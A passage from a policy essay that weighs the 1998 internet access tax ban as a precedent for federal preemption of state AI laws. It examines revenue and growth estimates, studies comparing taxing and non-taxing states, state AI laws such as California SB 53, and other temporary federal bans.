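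This is an upper bound, because Mazerov assumed that every state with a sales tax would have applied it to internet access. California accounts for $1.29 billion, about a fifth of the total, but it had banned these taxes itself. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Tax Policy And the Internet* (2000), Governor Pete Wilson signed a three-year ban on August 24, 1998, two months before the federal one. (The Congressional Research Service dates it to 1999.) Some California localities had proposed taxing internet access, so the legislature was blocking taxes that could have been imposed.

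Some of the exempt states also gave up the tax voluntarily. North Dakota, for example, voted in 2015 to end its tax in mid-2017, three years before federal law would have required it. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office had no information suggesting that other states would soon start taxing internet access.

The ban took effect when fewer than a fifth of American households were online, so most legislatures never had to decide whether to tax a service that nearly everyone bought. The 27 states that taxed DSL are the best evidence of what legislatures might have done, since a state that taxed DSL would probably have taxed cable internet too. If those 27 were about average among the states Mazerov covered, excluding California, the tax would have raised nearly $4 billion in 2012. This figure is only illustrative, since legislators might have dropped the tax once nearly every household was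 paying it.

Both sides had reasons to prefer a large number. Mazerov wanted to show what states were losing. *Lifting The Ban On Internet Taxes Can Cost Consumers $16.4 Billion*, from the center-right American Action Forum, estimated what customers might pay if states taxed access at the same rates as wireless service. Its figure is two and a half times Mazerov's, but it also depends on states choosing to tax. The Congressional Research Service said states could raise "as much as" $6.5 billion, the lower figure, but Boesen cited the agency as saying "at least" that amount.

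Internet companies did not originally ask for a permanent exemption. Mazerov quotes Jill Lesser of America Online telling Congress in 1998 that she imagined all the revenue she had described would eventually "be subject to some kind of taxation". Two years later, America Online's representative on the federal study commission voted to make the ban permanent.

### Taxing what people buy online

States had good reason to tax what customers bought through their internet connections. A household that replaced cable television with streaming often stopped paying sales tax on most of its viewing, and someone who switched from text messages to a free app stopped paying tax on messages.

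States worked together to simplify their sales taxes, hoping to collect from distant sellers, and created the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, whose members share definitions and rules. In 2007 the members added definitions for downloaded films, music and books, and a catch-all category for other electronic products.

Members of the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement can choose what to tax, but they have to use the same definitions. Kentucky, for example, taxes digital photographs and magazines but not films. A member that wants to tax streaming subscriptions must say so in its law, so companies don't have to guess whether a tax on downloads also covers streaming. The agreement had 23 full members and one associate by June 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Taxation of Digital Products* (2025), and Connecticut and Mississippi followed its approach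 without joining. California, New York, Texas and Florida never joined, which limits how much uniformity the agreement can offer.

States could agree on what counts as an AI developer or a safety incident and still disagree about what to require. This middle course gets too little attention in the AI debate, which often seems to be about choosing between fifty different rules and one federal rule. The tax agreement suggests that many states would cooperate but some of the largest would not.

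After the Supreme Court dropped the physical-presence rule in 2018, states moved faster to tax software that customers use over the internet. Webster's *States Expand Sales Tax into New Frontiers* lists eight state laws that extend or confirm taxes on digital products and services, with start dates from July 2024 to January 2027. Vermont ended an exemption for remotely accessed software, Maryland put a 3% tax on data and information technology services, Washington extended its sales tax to advertising, and Maine began taxing streaming. A broad Virginia bill died in committee in 2026.

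California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 122 on June 29, 2026. From January 2027, it will apply sales tax to prewritten software, whether customers download it or use it remotely. More than 20 states already taxed such software in some form, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BDO's *California Moves to Subject Digital Prewritten Software to Sales and Use Tax* reports that the state expects the tax to raise about $2 billion a year, including local revenue. That is more than the $1.29 billion that Mazerov thought California was forgoing on internet access in 2012, though the figures are more than a decade apart. The tax will probably apply to paid chatbots too, adding $1.45 to a $20 subscription at the statewide rate of 7.25%.

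The ban on discriminatory taxes influenced how states wrote these laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures warns that a state that exempts printed newspapers should not tax digital ones, and it suggests taxing digital products only if the state would tax them in physical form, as Utah does. The 2025 AI moratorium's exception for general laws followed a similar principle, but it would not have protected rules written for problems that only AI causes.

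### Regulating the internet

States wrote rules for the internet throughout the ban. In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data. It took effect in July 2003, and other states showed little interest until 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to identity thieves. ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians, because only California required it. Legislators elsewhere could see that their constituents had no such right, and by 2018 all fifty states had a breach-notification law, though Congress still has not passed a general one.

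California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. Delaware and Nevada later passed similar laws, but most states did not need to, because a website that posts a policy for Californians shows it to everyone. The act therefore changed websites across the country with little copying by other states, unlike the breach law, which protected only the residents of states that copied it.

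States also copied California selectively. In 2018 it became the first state to pass a broad consumer privacy law, which gave people rights over the data that companies hold about them. About twenty states have passed broad privacy laws since, but most are closer to Virginia's 2021 law, which businesses generally found easier to accept.

Federal officials tried to stop some state internet rules. In 2003 California passed a strict law against unsolicited commercial email, but before it took effect Congress overrode most of it by enacting a weaker federal law. Later, the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and tried to prevent states from writing their own. A federal appeals court upheld the repeal in 2019 but struck down the provision that blocked the states. MultiState (2019),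 a firm that tracks state policy, counted 39 states where lawmakers or governors had proposed or taken action on net neutrality since 2018, although many of these efforts were only bills or resolutions.

The net neutrality case is a closer parallel to the 2025 AI moratorium than the tax ban is. In both, federal officials wanted to stop states from regulating a technology that the federal government had chosen not to regulate. The court objected that the commission lacked the authority to do this, but that objection would not apply to Congress in the same way.

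### The AI laws an override would reach

A state that couldn't tax internet access could tax software or streaming instead. A state's alternatives to a blocked AI law would depend on how the federal preemption is written. The June 2026 draft leaves states free to regulate the use of AI, while the 2025 House text would have left them little except general and criminal laws.

The table lists some of the main laws at stake and compares the House text with the FRONTIER Act, the narrowest of the main proposals whose terms are public.

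| State law | What it does | Status in December 2026 | 2025 House text | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 | Blocked | Replaced, if courts follow the sponsors |
| New York RAISE Act | Sets similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Due to start on January 1, 2027 | Blocked | Replaced, if courts follow the sponsors |
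| Colorado's AI law | Regulates AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending | Amended, postponed and under challenge in court | Blocked | Mostly survives |
| California SB 243 | Makes operators of companion chatbots disclose that they are AI and respond safely to talk of suicide | In force since January 2026 | Probably blocked | Survives |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Protects people's voices from unauthorized AI copies | In force since July 2024 | At risk | Survives |
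| Deepfake laws | Restrict fake sexual images or deceptive election material | In force in most states, though courts have struck some down | Blocked unless criminal | Survive |

The June draft falls between the two. Illinois' safety law for advanced AI, SB315, is also at stake under both 2026 House texts.

### What the laws in force have taught

States have learned most from the laws that went wrong. New York City has required employers since July 2023 to publish an independent bias audit of any automated tool that plays a large part in their hiring decisions. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool plays a large enough part to be covered. An employer can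 leave the final choice to a manager, conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing. Legislatures that want audits now know not to let companies decide whether the requirement applies to them.

In 2024 Utah required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with AI. A year later it decided the rule was too broad and limited it mainly to customers who ask and to sensitive conversations, such as those about health. In August 2025 a federal court struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it restricted too much speech and the other because it conflicted with the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts. Other states can avoid these problems when they draft their own laws.

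Other states have learned from Colorado's AI law mainly how hard such a law is to write. The legislature passed it in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 while businesses, consumer groups and the governor argued over the duties it imposes. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. It is hard to know how much Colorado's trouble influenced him, but officials in other states had a year to watch it before deciding on their own bills.

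SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months and is meant to prevent rare disasters, so it is too early to say whether it makes anyone safer. The largest developers have kept releasing new models while following it. The law has also influenced Congress. The June 2026 federal draft uses California's revenue threshold, definition of a catastrophe and deadlines for reporting incidents. A rule that companies already follow is easier to adopt than a new one.

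This is the strongest evidence in the AI debate for letting states legislate first. If the 2025 moratorium had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, and the sponsors of the 2026 draft would have had no working American example to build on. It also undercuts the claim that pausing state laws would give Congress time to learn, because much of what Congress learned came from a state law the pause would have blocked.

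### States as testing grounds

The usual argument for state experiments comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent that a state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country". Hung (2026) applies the idea to AI in a law review article, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, and argues that the 2025 moratorium would have ruled out experiments as well as conflicting laws. One of his examples is Portland, Oregon, which restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. If the rule turns out to be a mistake, most of the harm falls on shops in Portland, and other cities can decline to copy it.

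Differences between state laws are expensive for companies, but they can also show whether a law works. States adopted breach-notification laws in different years, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity theft before and after each state's law with the trend elsewhere. Their paper, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. If Congress had imposed one national rule in 2002, the researchers would have had no states without the law to compare.

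Legislators don't always use the evidence, though. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found that American cities learned from one another about smoking restrictions, but also imitated larger neighbors, worried about losing business to nearby towns and responded to state governments. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim examined more than 700 state policies and found that states tended to copy their neighbors until about 2000, but have since mostly copied states with similar politics. A good result in California may therefore not persuade legislators in Texas. AI may be a partial exception, since Republican and Democratic states have both passed laws on chatbots and deepfakes.

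Critics of state AI laws reply that Brandeis's condition does not hold. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so if California requires a test, everyone gets the tested model and shares the cost or the delay. Voters in Ohio have no say in California's legislature. The Supreme Court has done little to limit this kind of influence. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California rule on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, although nearly all the farms were in other states. If Congress thinks one state has too much influence over the rest, it will probably have to act itself.

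This objection is sound for laws on how companies build models, but much weaker for laws on how people use them. A hospital in Idaho can follow Idaho's rules on telling patients about AI without changing anything in Oregon. Even for model development, a large state's rule applies nationally only if companies find it cheaper to follow everywhere. A company can publish one safety plan for everyone at almost no extra cost, just as websites did with privacy policies. But it can easily send breach notices or turn off a chatbot feature in only one state.

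By this test, Congress chose an odd target in 1998. A tax on internet access is about as local as state policy gets. States could have tried different rates, and others could have watched whether people canceled their service. The case for a single federal rule is stronger for AI safety testing than it ever was for internet bills. The case for banning state laws on how schools, employers and hospitals use AI is closer to the case for the tax ban, and such a ban would do more harm, because states can learn the most from these laws.

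A federal ceiling limited to safety rules for the largest developers would prevent fewer useful state experiments than it might seem, because no state can run a clean trial of such a rule if its effects reach the whole country. But states are the only American governments that have written binding safety rules of this kind, and a ceiling would stop them from improving on a weak federal rule. If Congress sets a single national rule, it could keep some of the benefit of state rulemaking by letting states propose stricter requirements and requiring the federal regulator to answer within a fixed time.

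## Whether the ban helped the internet grow

Supporters of an AI override say that the tax ban sped up the growth of the internet and the online economy, and that pausing state AI laws would do the same for AI. The ban probably helped the internet a little, since taxes raise prices and some people buy less when prices rise, but the two studies that compared states with and without access taxes found no clear difference in how many people subscribed. Even knowing the ban's exact effect would be little help in predicting the effects of AI regulation, which doesn't raise prices the way a tax does.

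### How CCIA gets to $48 billion

The most detailed version of the claim comes from CCIA, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Trevor Wagener, its chief economist, estimated what would have happened in 2014 if states had been taxing internet access. His calculation has four steps:

1. Taxes raise the price of a connection by 2.5%.
2. Customers give up about 5 million connections, which is 1.2% of fixed broadband and 1.7% of mobile broadband.
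3. Losing those connections lowers national output by about $48 billion.
4. Federal tax receipts change by about 17% of any change in output, so they fall by a little over $8 billion.

The price rise is modest, at $1 a month on the average price of about $40 that Michael Mazerov of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calculated. CCIA calls the estimated rise conservative because many states would have charged more. The estimate assumes that providers would have passed the whole tax on to customers, which is reasonable for a sales tax.

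The 5 million figure comes from a 2014 study by George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a nonprofit policy group. He predicted cancellations from how sensitive customers are to price (the price elasticity of demand) rather than observing them. In CCIA's version, a 1% price rise reduces fixed connections by about 0.5% and mobile connections by about 0.7%. Phoenix Center's *New Study Shows Failure to Renew Internet Tax Freedom Act Will Set* (2014) gives a more extreme case, in which a 10% tax returns fixed-line adoption to its 2008 level, erasing six years of growth.

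The output step is the weakest. Dividing $48 billion by 5 million connections gives $9,600 a year per connection, about twenty times what the customer paid. But people who would cancel over an extra $1 a month value the service at no more than $12 a year above its price, so almost all of the $9,600 would have to be a benefit to other people.

New internet users do bring some benefit to people already online. The Congressional Research Service notes that each one gives them another person to deal with or sell to, though it also cites scholars who think this benefit shrinks as the network fills up. The network was already fairly full by 2014, and a customer who dropped a mobile data plan might have kept a home connection and so remained part of the online economy.

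CCIA took its link between connections and output from earlier research on broadband and economic growth. Technology Policy Institute's *The Broadband Bonus*, which summarizes work by the Harvard economist Shane Greenstein, warns that most such studies credit broadband with all the gains from the internet, when they should count only the gains from upgrading from dial-up. CCIA doesn't show how it combined the three studies it cites, so nobody can check how much this overcounting inflates its $48 billion figure.

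### How many states would have taxed

CCIA's total also depends on how many states would have taxed access if Congress had let them. Mazerov objected when the National Taxpayers Union, an anti-tax group, treated his upper-bound estimate of lost revenue as a forecast. In a letter in The Washington Times (2014), he wrote that states would have to decide to impose the tax and that there was "little enthusiasm among state and local officials" for it. The group had conceded in *Logging on to Americans' Wallets* (2007) that nobody could predict exactly what states would do.

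The table scales CCIA's figures by the share of the country's connections in states that would have taxed them. The last column uses a 7% tax rate, which is closer to an ordinary combined state and local sales tax.

| Share of connections taxed | Connections lost at 2.5% | Output lost at 2.5% | Federal tax lost at 2.5% | Output lost at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 million | $48 billion | $8.2 billion | $134 billion |
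| 60% | 3 million | $29 billion | $4.9 billion | $81 billion |
| One third | 1.7 million | $16 billion | $2.7 billion | $45 billion |
| One tenth | 0.5 million | $4.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $13 billion |

The 60% row roughly shows the result if the 27 states that once taxed DSL had gone on to tax all internet access. In that case, CCIA's total at a 2.5% tax falls to $29 billion. But the 2.5% could also be read as a national average that already allows for states that wouldn't tax, because a 7% tax on a third of connections produces almost the same total as a 2.5% tax on all of them. CCIA doesn't say which it means. Either way, the count should exclude the seven states that still taxed access in 2014, since the ban wasn't sparing their residents the tax.

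The revenue states lost to the ban and the ban's effect on growth both depend on how many states would have taxed internet access without it. If few would have, both effects were small, and if nearly all would have, both were large. Advocates on either side who cite a high figure for one and a low figure for the other are being somewhat inconsistent.

The ban was also an expensive way to win subscribers. Even by CCIA's numbers, a tax of $1 a month would lead only 12 of every 1,000 fixed-line customers to cancel. The other 988 would pay it, so state and local governments give up nearly $12,000 a year to keep 12 people online. That is about $1,000 per person, while the connection itself costs $480 a year. The Congressional Research Service argues more generally that a tax break for everyone mostly rewards people who would have bought the service anyway.

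### Comparing taxing and non-taxing states

Because the grandfather clause let some states keep their taxes, researchers could check whether fewer people went online in those states.

*Has Internet Access Taxation Affected Internet Use?* (Bruce, Deskins and Fox, 2004) studied the ban's early years using data on every state for 1998, 2000 and 2001, and counted ten states that still taxed internet access. It found no evidence in any of its analyses that the taxes affected the share of people with internet access. The test is useful because it covers the years when the internet was new and the ban's supporters think it most needed protection.

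It can't rule out a small effect, though. Under CCIA's assumptions, a 6% tax would reduce fixed subscriptions by about 3%. In a state where half of households were online, that would be a gap of 1.5 percentage points. A gap that small is easy to miss with only ten taxing states, which differ from the others in many ways.

Congress ordered the other test when it renewed the ban in 2004. For *Telecommunications* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) used a survey of 1,501 households from early 2005 and asked officials in 48 states and the District of Columbia whether their state or its localities taxed internet access. It then estimated whether living in a taxing state made a household less likely to buy broadband, allowing for income, education, age, location and the number of local providers. The estimate used 901 of the households, leaving out those that couldn't get broadband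 or had left questions blank.

Households in taxing states were less likely to have broadband, but the gap wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. If the taxes made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers normally want less than 5%. GAO called the tax perhaps "a weakly significant factor" and said it couldn't tell whether the tax or something else about those states was responsible.

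GAO did not state the size of the gap directly, but its coefficients imply about 6 percentage points, in a sample where 34% of households had broadband. That is a big difference but a very uncertain one, with a margin of error from about 13 points lower to slightly higher. The survey is therefore consistent with no effect, with CCIA's small effect, and with an effect several times larger than CCIA's.

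The tax measure was also crude. GAO recorded whether a state taxed access but not the rate, and it had no data on prices. More than half the households in the sample lived in a "taxing" state, far more than the states with the original access taxes could account for, so GAO probably also counted states that taxed only DSL. Cable customers in those states paid no tax, which would tend to hide an effect. But the taxing states may have had less broadband for unrelated reasons, which would exaggerate the effect.

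GAO also examined whether the taxes discouraged companies from offering broadband. In a sample of 1,402 households, 91% of which could get broadband, it found no statistically significant effect. The difference was again in the direction one would expect from a tax, but chance could explain it much more easily.

### Why supporters expect a larger effect

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that supports the ban, disputes Mazerov's reading of the GAO study and prefers research on prices. ITIF (2014) cites Austan Goolsbee, later the chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, who estimated the elasticity of demand for broadband at between 2.15 and 3.50, with an average of 2.75. At that average, CCIA's 2.5% price rise would reduce subscriptions by about 7%, four to six times the drop CCIA assumes, and a 6% sales tax would reduce them by about a sixth.

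Goolsbee based his figure on late-1990s surveys that asked people what they would pay for broadband, when most of them had never had it. People are often more willing to do without something they haven't tried, so his figure may be about right for 1999 and much too high for 2014.

ITIF also cites a study by Rappoport, Alleman and Taylor, which found that each dollar of tax on an average $52 cell phone bill cut spending on the service by more than $1.60. ITIF argues that mobile data is even easier to give up than phone service, so a tax should reduce spending on it more. That argument is weaker now, because Orujov (2025), who studied broadband demand in the European Union and neighboring countries to its east, describes broadband as turning from a discretionary purchase into an essential utility. His results also depend heavily on how he measures price. Every version of his analysis found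 a significant effect when he measured price against income, but only a quarter did when he adjusted it for purchasing power.

Some evidence suggests that cost kept few people offline. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2007) noted that most households without broadband had no computer, weren't interested or had too little experience of the internet to see the point, and that many places had no service at all. It thought a price cut of 5% or 10% would rarely change that. In a 2013 Pew survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, only about 6% of adults who didn't use the internet blamed the cost of access. This is good evidence about people who never went online, but weaker evidence about families deciding whether to upgrade from dial-up, for whom a few dollars might have mattered more.

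If Goolsbee's estimate had held for actual customers, internet adoption in a state with a 6% tax should have noticeably lagged its neighbors'. Bruce and his colleagues found no such lag in the dial-up years, and GAO found a gap of about the size the estimate implied but couldn't attribute it to the tax. A fair guess is that access taxes delayed broadband for some households but kept few people offline permanently.

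The best opportunity to test whether the ban helped the internet grow came in 2020, when the last states with access taxes lost them on the same day. EY (2020) lists notices from South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin that their taxes would stop on July 1. A researcher could compare how subscriptions changed in those states and in states that had never taxed access, but no such study seems to exist. It would be hard to do well because the pandemic had already moved schools and offices online that spring, which affected demand for home internet much more than a few dollars a month. The taxes could also help broadband. SDPB reported that the end of South Dakota's tax threatened a source of money for building it.

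### Growth after 1998

CCIA's article also relies on timing. High-speed internet went from almost nobody in 1998 to more than 90% of American households, which CCIA describes as the broadband revolution "that followed" the Act. But the timing doesn't show that the Act caused this growth, because phone and cable companies also upgraded their networks in those years, and video, games and shopping gave people a reason to pay for speed.

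The federal government was also trying several policies at once. In 2007, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed the tax ban alongside faster tax write-offs for companies' investment, easier access to federal land for network builders, lighter regulation and changes to cable franchising. Nobody could tell from national growth alone which of these mattered. The states that kept their taxes are a better guide because they shared the other federal policies and the same new websites, and in those states, too, residents went online.

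A comparison with other countries seems to point the opposite way. ITIF's *The Case for Tax-Free Internet Access* (2007) reports that the United States fell from 4th to 15th in broadband adoption among 30 developed countries between 2001 and 2007. Free Press' *Broadband Reality Check II* found that fourteen of those countries had added broadband faster than the United States from 2001 to 2005. The ban was in force for most of that time. The decline doesn't show that the ban failed either, although it would by CCIA's reasoning, since the ranking also depended on what other governments and companies were doing. ITIF took the decline as a reason to make the ban permanent.

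The thirteen-month lapse in the ban in 2003 and 2004 doesn't show whether the ban helped the internet grow, because no state imposed an access tax during it. *The Economic Impact of Taxing Internet Access* (Michel and Beach, 2004), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, predicted at the time that such taxes would reduce output, incomes and employment, but the lapse did not test that prediction.

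### From a price rise to a rule

CCIA's $48 billion is the effect of adding $1 to every monthly bill, but most regulation doesn't add a fixed amount to every bill. A company that has to write a safety plan or audit its software pays about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, that would be 2 cents per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $200 per customer for one with 10,000.

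The large company's prices would barely change, so demand for its product would barely change either. For the small company, the cost may be enough to keep it out of the market, and broadband customers' reactions to a 2.5% price rise don't show whether that would happen. GAO's test of whether taxes kept providers out of an area is more relevant, though a tax that customers pay deters entry much less than a large bill due before the first sale. Legislatures can also avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies, as California did when it aimed its main safety duties at the largest developers.

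Some AI rules resemble a tax. If a state required a person to review every loan application that a program rejected, the lender's costs would rise with each rejection, and the evidence on prices would be more relevant. But CCIA lists only delayed releases, smaller markets and legal risk as ways that state laws slow AI down. None of these is a price increase, and the tax ban had little to do with them.

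CCIA also leaves out what governments would have done with the tax money, a flaw that a careful economist could fix. The benefits of a safety rule are harder to include because they often don't show up in economic output. If a biased hiring program rejects a qualified applicant and the job goes to someone equally good, output is unchanged, but the rejected applicant is still out of work.

### Estimates of what state AI laws cost

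The main estimates of what state AI laws cost come from business groups that want Congress to override them.

| Who | What they estimate | Figure | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, May 2025 | Federal budget gain from an override, over ten years | Up to $269 billion | Projected AI gains, converted into tax revenue and cheaper federal contracts |
| CCIA, November 2025 | The same, 2026 to 2035 | About $600 billion | The same, with a different forecast of AI's gains |
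| US Chamber of Commerce, November 2025 | Cost of applying Colorado's AI law nationwide | 92,000 jobs, from slower AI investment by small businesses | A commercial model of the economy |
| US Chamber of Commerce, November 2025 | The same, if the law also lowers productivity | Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of output by 2030 | The same model, with a 1% fall in productivity as an input |

CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) assumed that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to annual economic growth, and that consistent rules would increase federal contractors' use of AI by 20%. Six months later, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) more than doubled the total without any new evidence about the effect of state laws. Wagener had switched to a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research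 group at the University of Pennsylvania, in which AI's benefits grow to 1.5% of output by 2035.

The November calculation adds AI's entire projected gain to the official economic forecast and credits all of that gain to preemption. In effect, it assumes that AI would add nothing to output before 2036 if states kept their laws. CCIA's own research contradicts this. It found that, with no override in place, nearly 40% of workers were already using AI several times a day in 2025, and that AI made its users 15% more productive on average. When CCIA estimated the savings on federal contracts, it assumed only a 20% increase in AI use. Crediting preemption with 20% of the output gain as well would cut the estimate of extra tax revenue from $561 billion to about $112 billion, though the 20% is itself a guess.

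A newer CCIA article estimates that preemption would add $100 billion of output for each month by which it speeds up AI. This is a more honest way to present the estimate because it leaves open how many months that would be, which can't be estimated from the tax ban.

The Chamber's analysis (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025) started from a Common Sense Institute study of Colorado's law, which projected that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. The Chamber's national figures don't fit this very well. Colorado has less than 2% of the country's population, so scaling up its $7 billion by population would give about $400 billion, over seven times the Chamber's number. The two may measure different things, such as a single year and a running total, but the Chamber doesn't explain the difference. The 1% fall in productivity behind the Chamber's larger estimate is also a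 projection, made before the law took effect, and Colorado has since amended and postponed it.

A more basic problem with the Chamber's exercise is that it doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork. It models every state adopting Colorado's law, which would make the rules the same everywhere. It therefore estimates the cost of a strict law, and a federal law with the same requirements would cost as much. To measure the cost of a patchwork, someone would have to compare the cost of following many different laws with the cost of following a single law of similar strictness. Neither group has done this.

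The Chamber also says that new California rules will cost each small business there nearly $16,000 a year. That covers privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as automated decisions, so AI accounts for only part of it. Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller firms. For a shop with $500,000 in annual sales, $16,000 is 3.2% of revenue, but for a company with $10 million it is less than 0.2%. According to the Chamber, a third of small business owners said they would use AI less if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. Those answers show that owners are worried, but they are weak evidence of how owners will respond to a law they haven't yet had to follow, much like a survey about broadband in 1999.

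State privacy laws are a better guide than the tax ban to how differing state rules burden companies, because companies have had to comply with them. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told a 2025 conference that the differing privacy laws were "not ideal" but had become "manageable" because states had adopted similar concepts, according to IAPP. He doubted that AI laws would be as similar and thought differing state rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging". Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who worked on privacy bills, said most companies could already comply with the privacy laws in force.

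The cost of complying with a patchwork of state AI laws depends much more on how far the laws differ than on how many there are. CCIA counts 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law, and it imagines every future law conflicting with at least one other state's. But a company can satisfy two different deadlines for reporting an incident by meeting the earlier one. Costs would be far higher if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's. CCIA warns of such conflicts but gives no example of two laws that conflict.

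## Other temporary federal bans and whether they ended

One law can't show how often temporary federal bans become lasting, so this section compares the internet tax moratorium with other measures. Congress has passed at least four others that it described as temporary or gave an end date. Three restrained the states, and one restrains a federal agency.

| Restriction | First term | Extensions | Outcome |
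|---|---|---|---|
| State income taxes on some out-of-state sellers | From 1959, with no end date; study due in July 1962 | None needed | Still in force |
| Federal safety rules for people on commercial spacecraft | 2004 to October 2012 | At least seven | Now due to end in January 2028 |
| State taxes on out-of-state banks | August 1973 to January 1976 | One, to September 1976 | Ended |
| State limits on interest rates for business loans | October 1974 to July 1977 | None | Ended, then returned in 1979 and grew |

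### A stopgap with no end date

In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld state income taxes on two out-of-state companies that had offices and sales staff in the taxing states. It also let stand a Louisiana tax on a company that had only salespeople there. Companies feared that one traveling salesman could expose them to income tax in every state he visited. Congress passed Public Law 86-272 within seven months of the main ruling.

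The law stops a state from taxing a company's net income if the company only solicits orders there for physical goods, and approves and ships those orders from outside the state. If a Missouri shoe company sends a salesman to Iowa and fills his orders from St. Louis, Iowa can't tax the profit. State officials objected to losing the revenue. A Colorado senator said his state might lose millions of dollars, and other critics pointed out that local shops would still pay the tax.

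According to *The 50th Anniversary of Stopgap Legislation* (Nellen 2009), the Senate Finance Committee called the bill a "stopgap or temporary solution" and Congress ordered a study, but Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee warned that a law without a termination date would not be a stopgap. The study came out in 1964 and 1965, at least two years late and more than 1,200 pages long. Congress changed nothing. In 1982 the General Accounting Office attributed this mainly to opposition from the states, which preferred to make their taxes more uniform themselves. That opposition helped to preserve a federal limit that many states had fought.

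Companies have since asked Congress, without success, to extend the law's protection to services and digital goods. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of P.L. 86-272's State Income Tax Immunity* (2025) describes growing disagreement over how the law applies online. Under the Multistate Tax Commission's 2021 guidance, a seller can lose its protection by helping customers through a chat window on its website. The Tax Foundation (2025) expects more litigation and higher compliance costs unless Congress updates the law.

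A federal restriction on states that was described as temporary can last 67 years, even as the economy moves away from the activity it covers. But Congress never had to vote to keep this one, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a temporary ban is due to expire.

### The spaceflight learning period

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, so that companies could gain experience first. The FAA still licenses launches and protects the public on the ground. Companies must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle. In 2024 Thierer cited this "learning period" alongside the tax ban.

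The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) lists the extensions of the spaceflight "learning period", which look much like the tax ban's. Congress first added three years and then eight, in laws on aviation and commercial space. In autumn 2023 it began passing short extensions, the first in a law that averted a government shutdown, according to SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations "Learning Period" for Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2023). Further laws moved the expiration date to March 2024, then May, then January 2025. In December 2024 the annual defense bill added three more years.

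To prepare for the ban's end, Congress in 2015 ordered a set of reports on whether the industry was ready for safety rules, including one from an independent body. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, delivered that report in 2023 and recommended letting the ban expire and giving the FAA the resources to take on the work. The FAA also said it was ready. But every operator on the FAA's industry advisory committee supported the ban, and the committee said the industry would be ready only once flights were routine, which "could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned that early rules might freeze designs before companies had found safer ones.

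The companies had a respectable case for keeping the ban. As of May 2025, no passenger or member of the public had died on a US commercial human spaceflight, and there had been only 51 missions to learn from. But RAND did not find that the ban had helped companies agree on voluntary safety standards, as they were supposed to do in the meantime. The FAA thought the lack of rules might have slowed the standards.

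The ban also has an exception that an AI law could borrow. The FAA may write rules in response to a death, a serious injury or an event that carried a high risk of either. The only accident to meet that test was the 2014 crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed a crew member during a test flight. The FAA wrote no new rules afterward, and investigators did not recommend any. An AI override with a similar exception would let states decide whether to write rules after a serious incident. A state legislature would probably act sooner than the FAA, which Congress has also told to promote the industry.

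This is the closest of the four cases to AI in subject, since both involve safety rules for a new technology and companies that want time to develop it. But the politics are quite different. Space passengers are few, and they sign forms accepting the risk, which most people affected by AI never do. The ban overrode no state laws. The main opponent of the extensions was a federal agency, which can write reports to Congress but can't campaign as governors and attorneys general do.

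### The ban on taxing out-of-state banks

From 1864, federal law let only a national bank's home state tax it, and states mostly treated their own state-chartered banks the same way. In 1969, Congress repealed the special rules and told states to treat national banks like state ones, starting in January 1973. That August, worried that taxes on out-of-state banks would interfere with interstate lending, Congress barred states from taxing those banks' income or receipts until January 1976.

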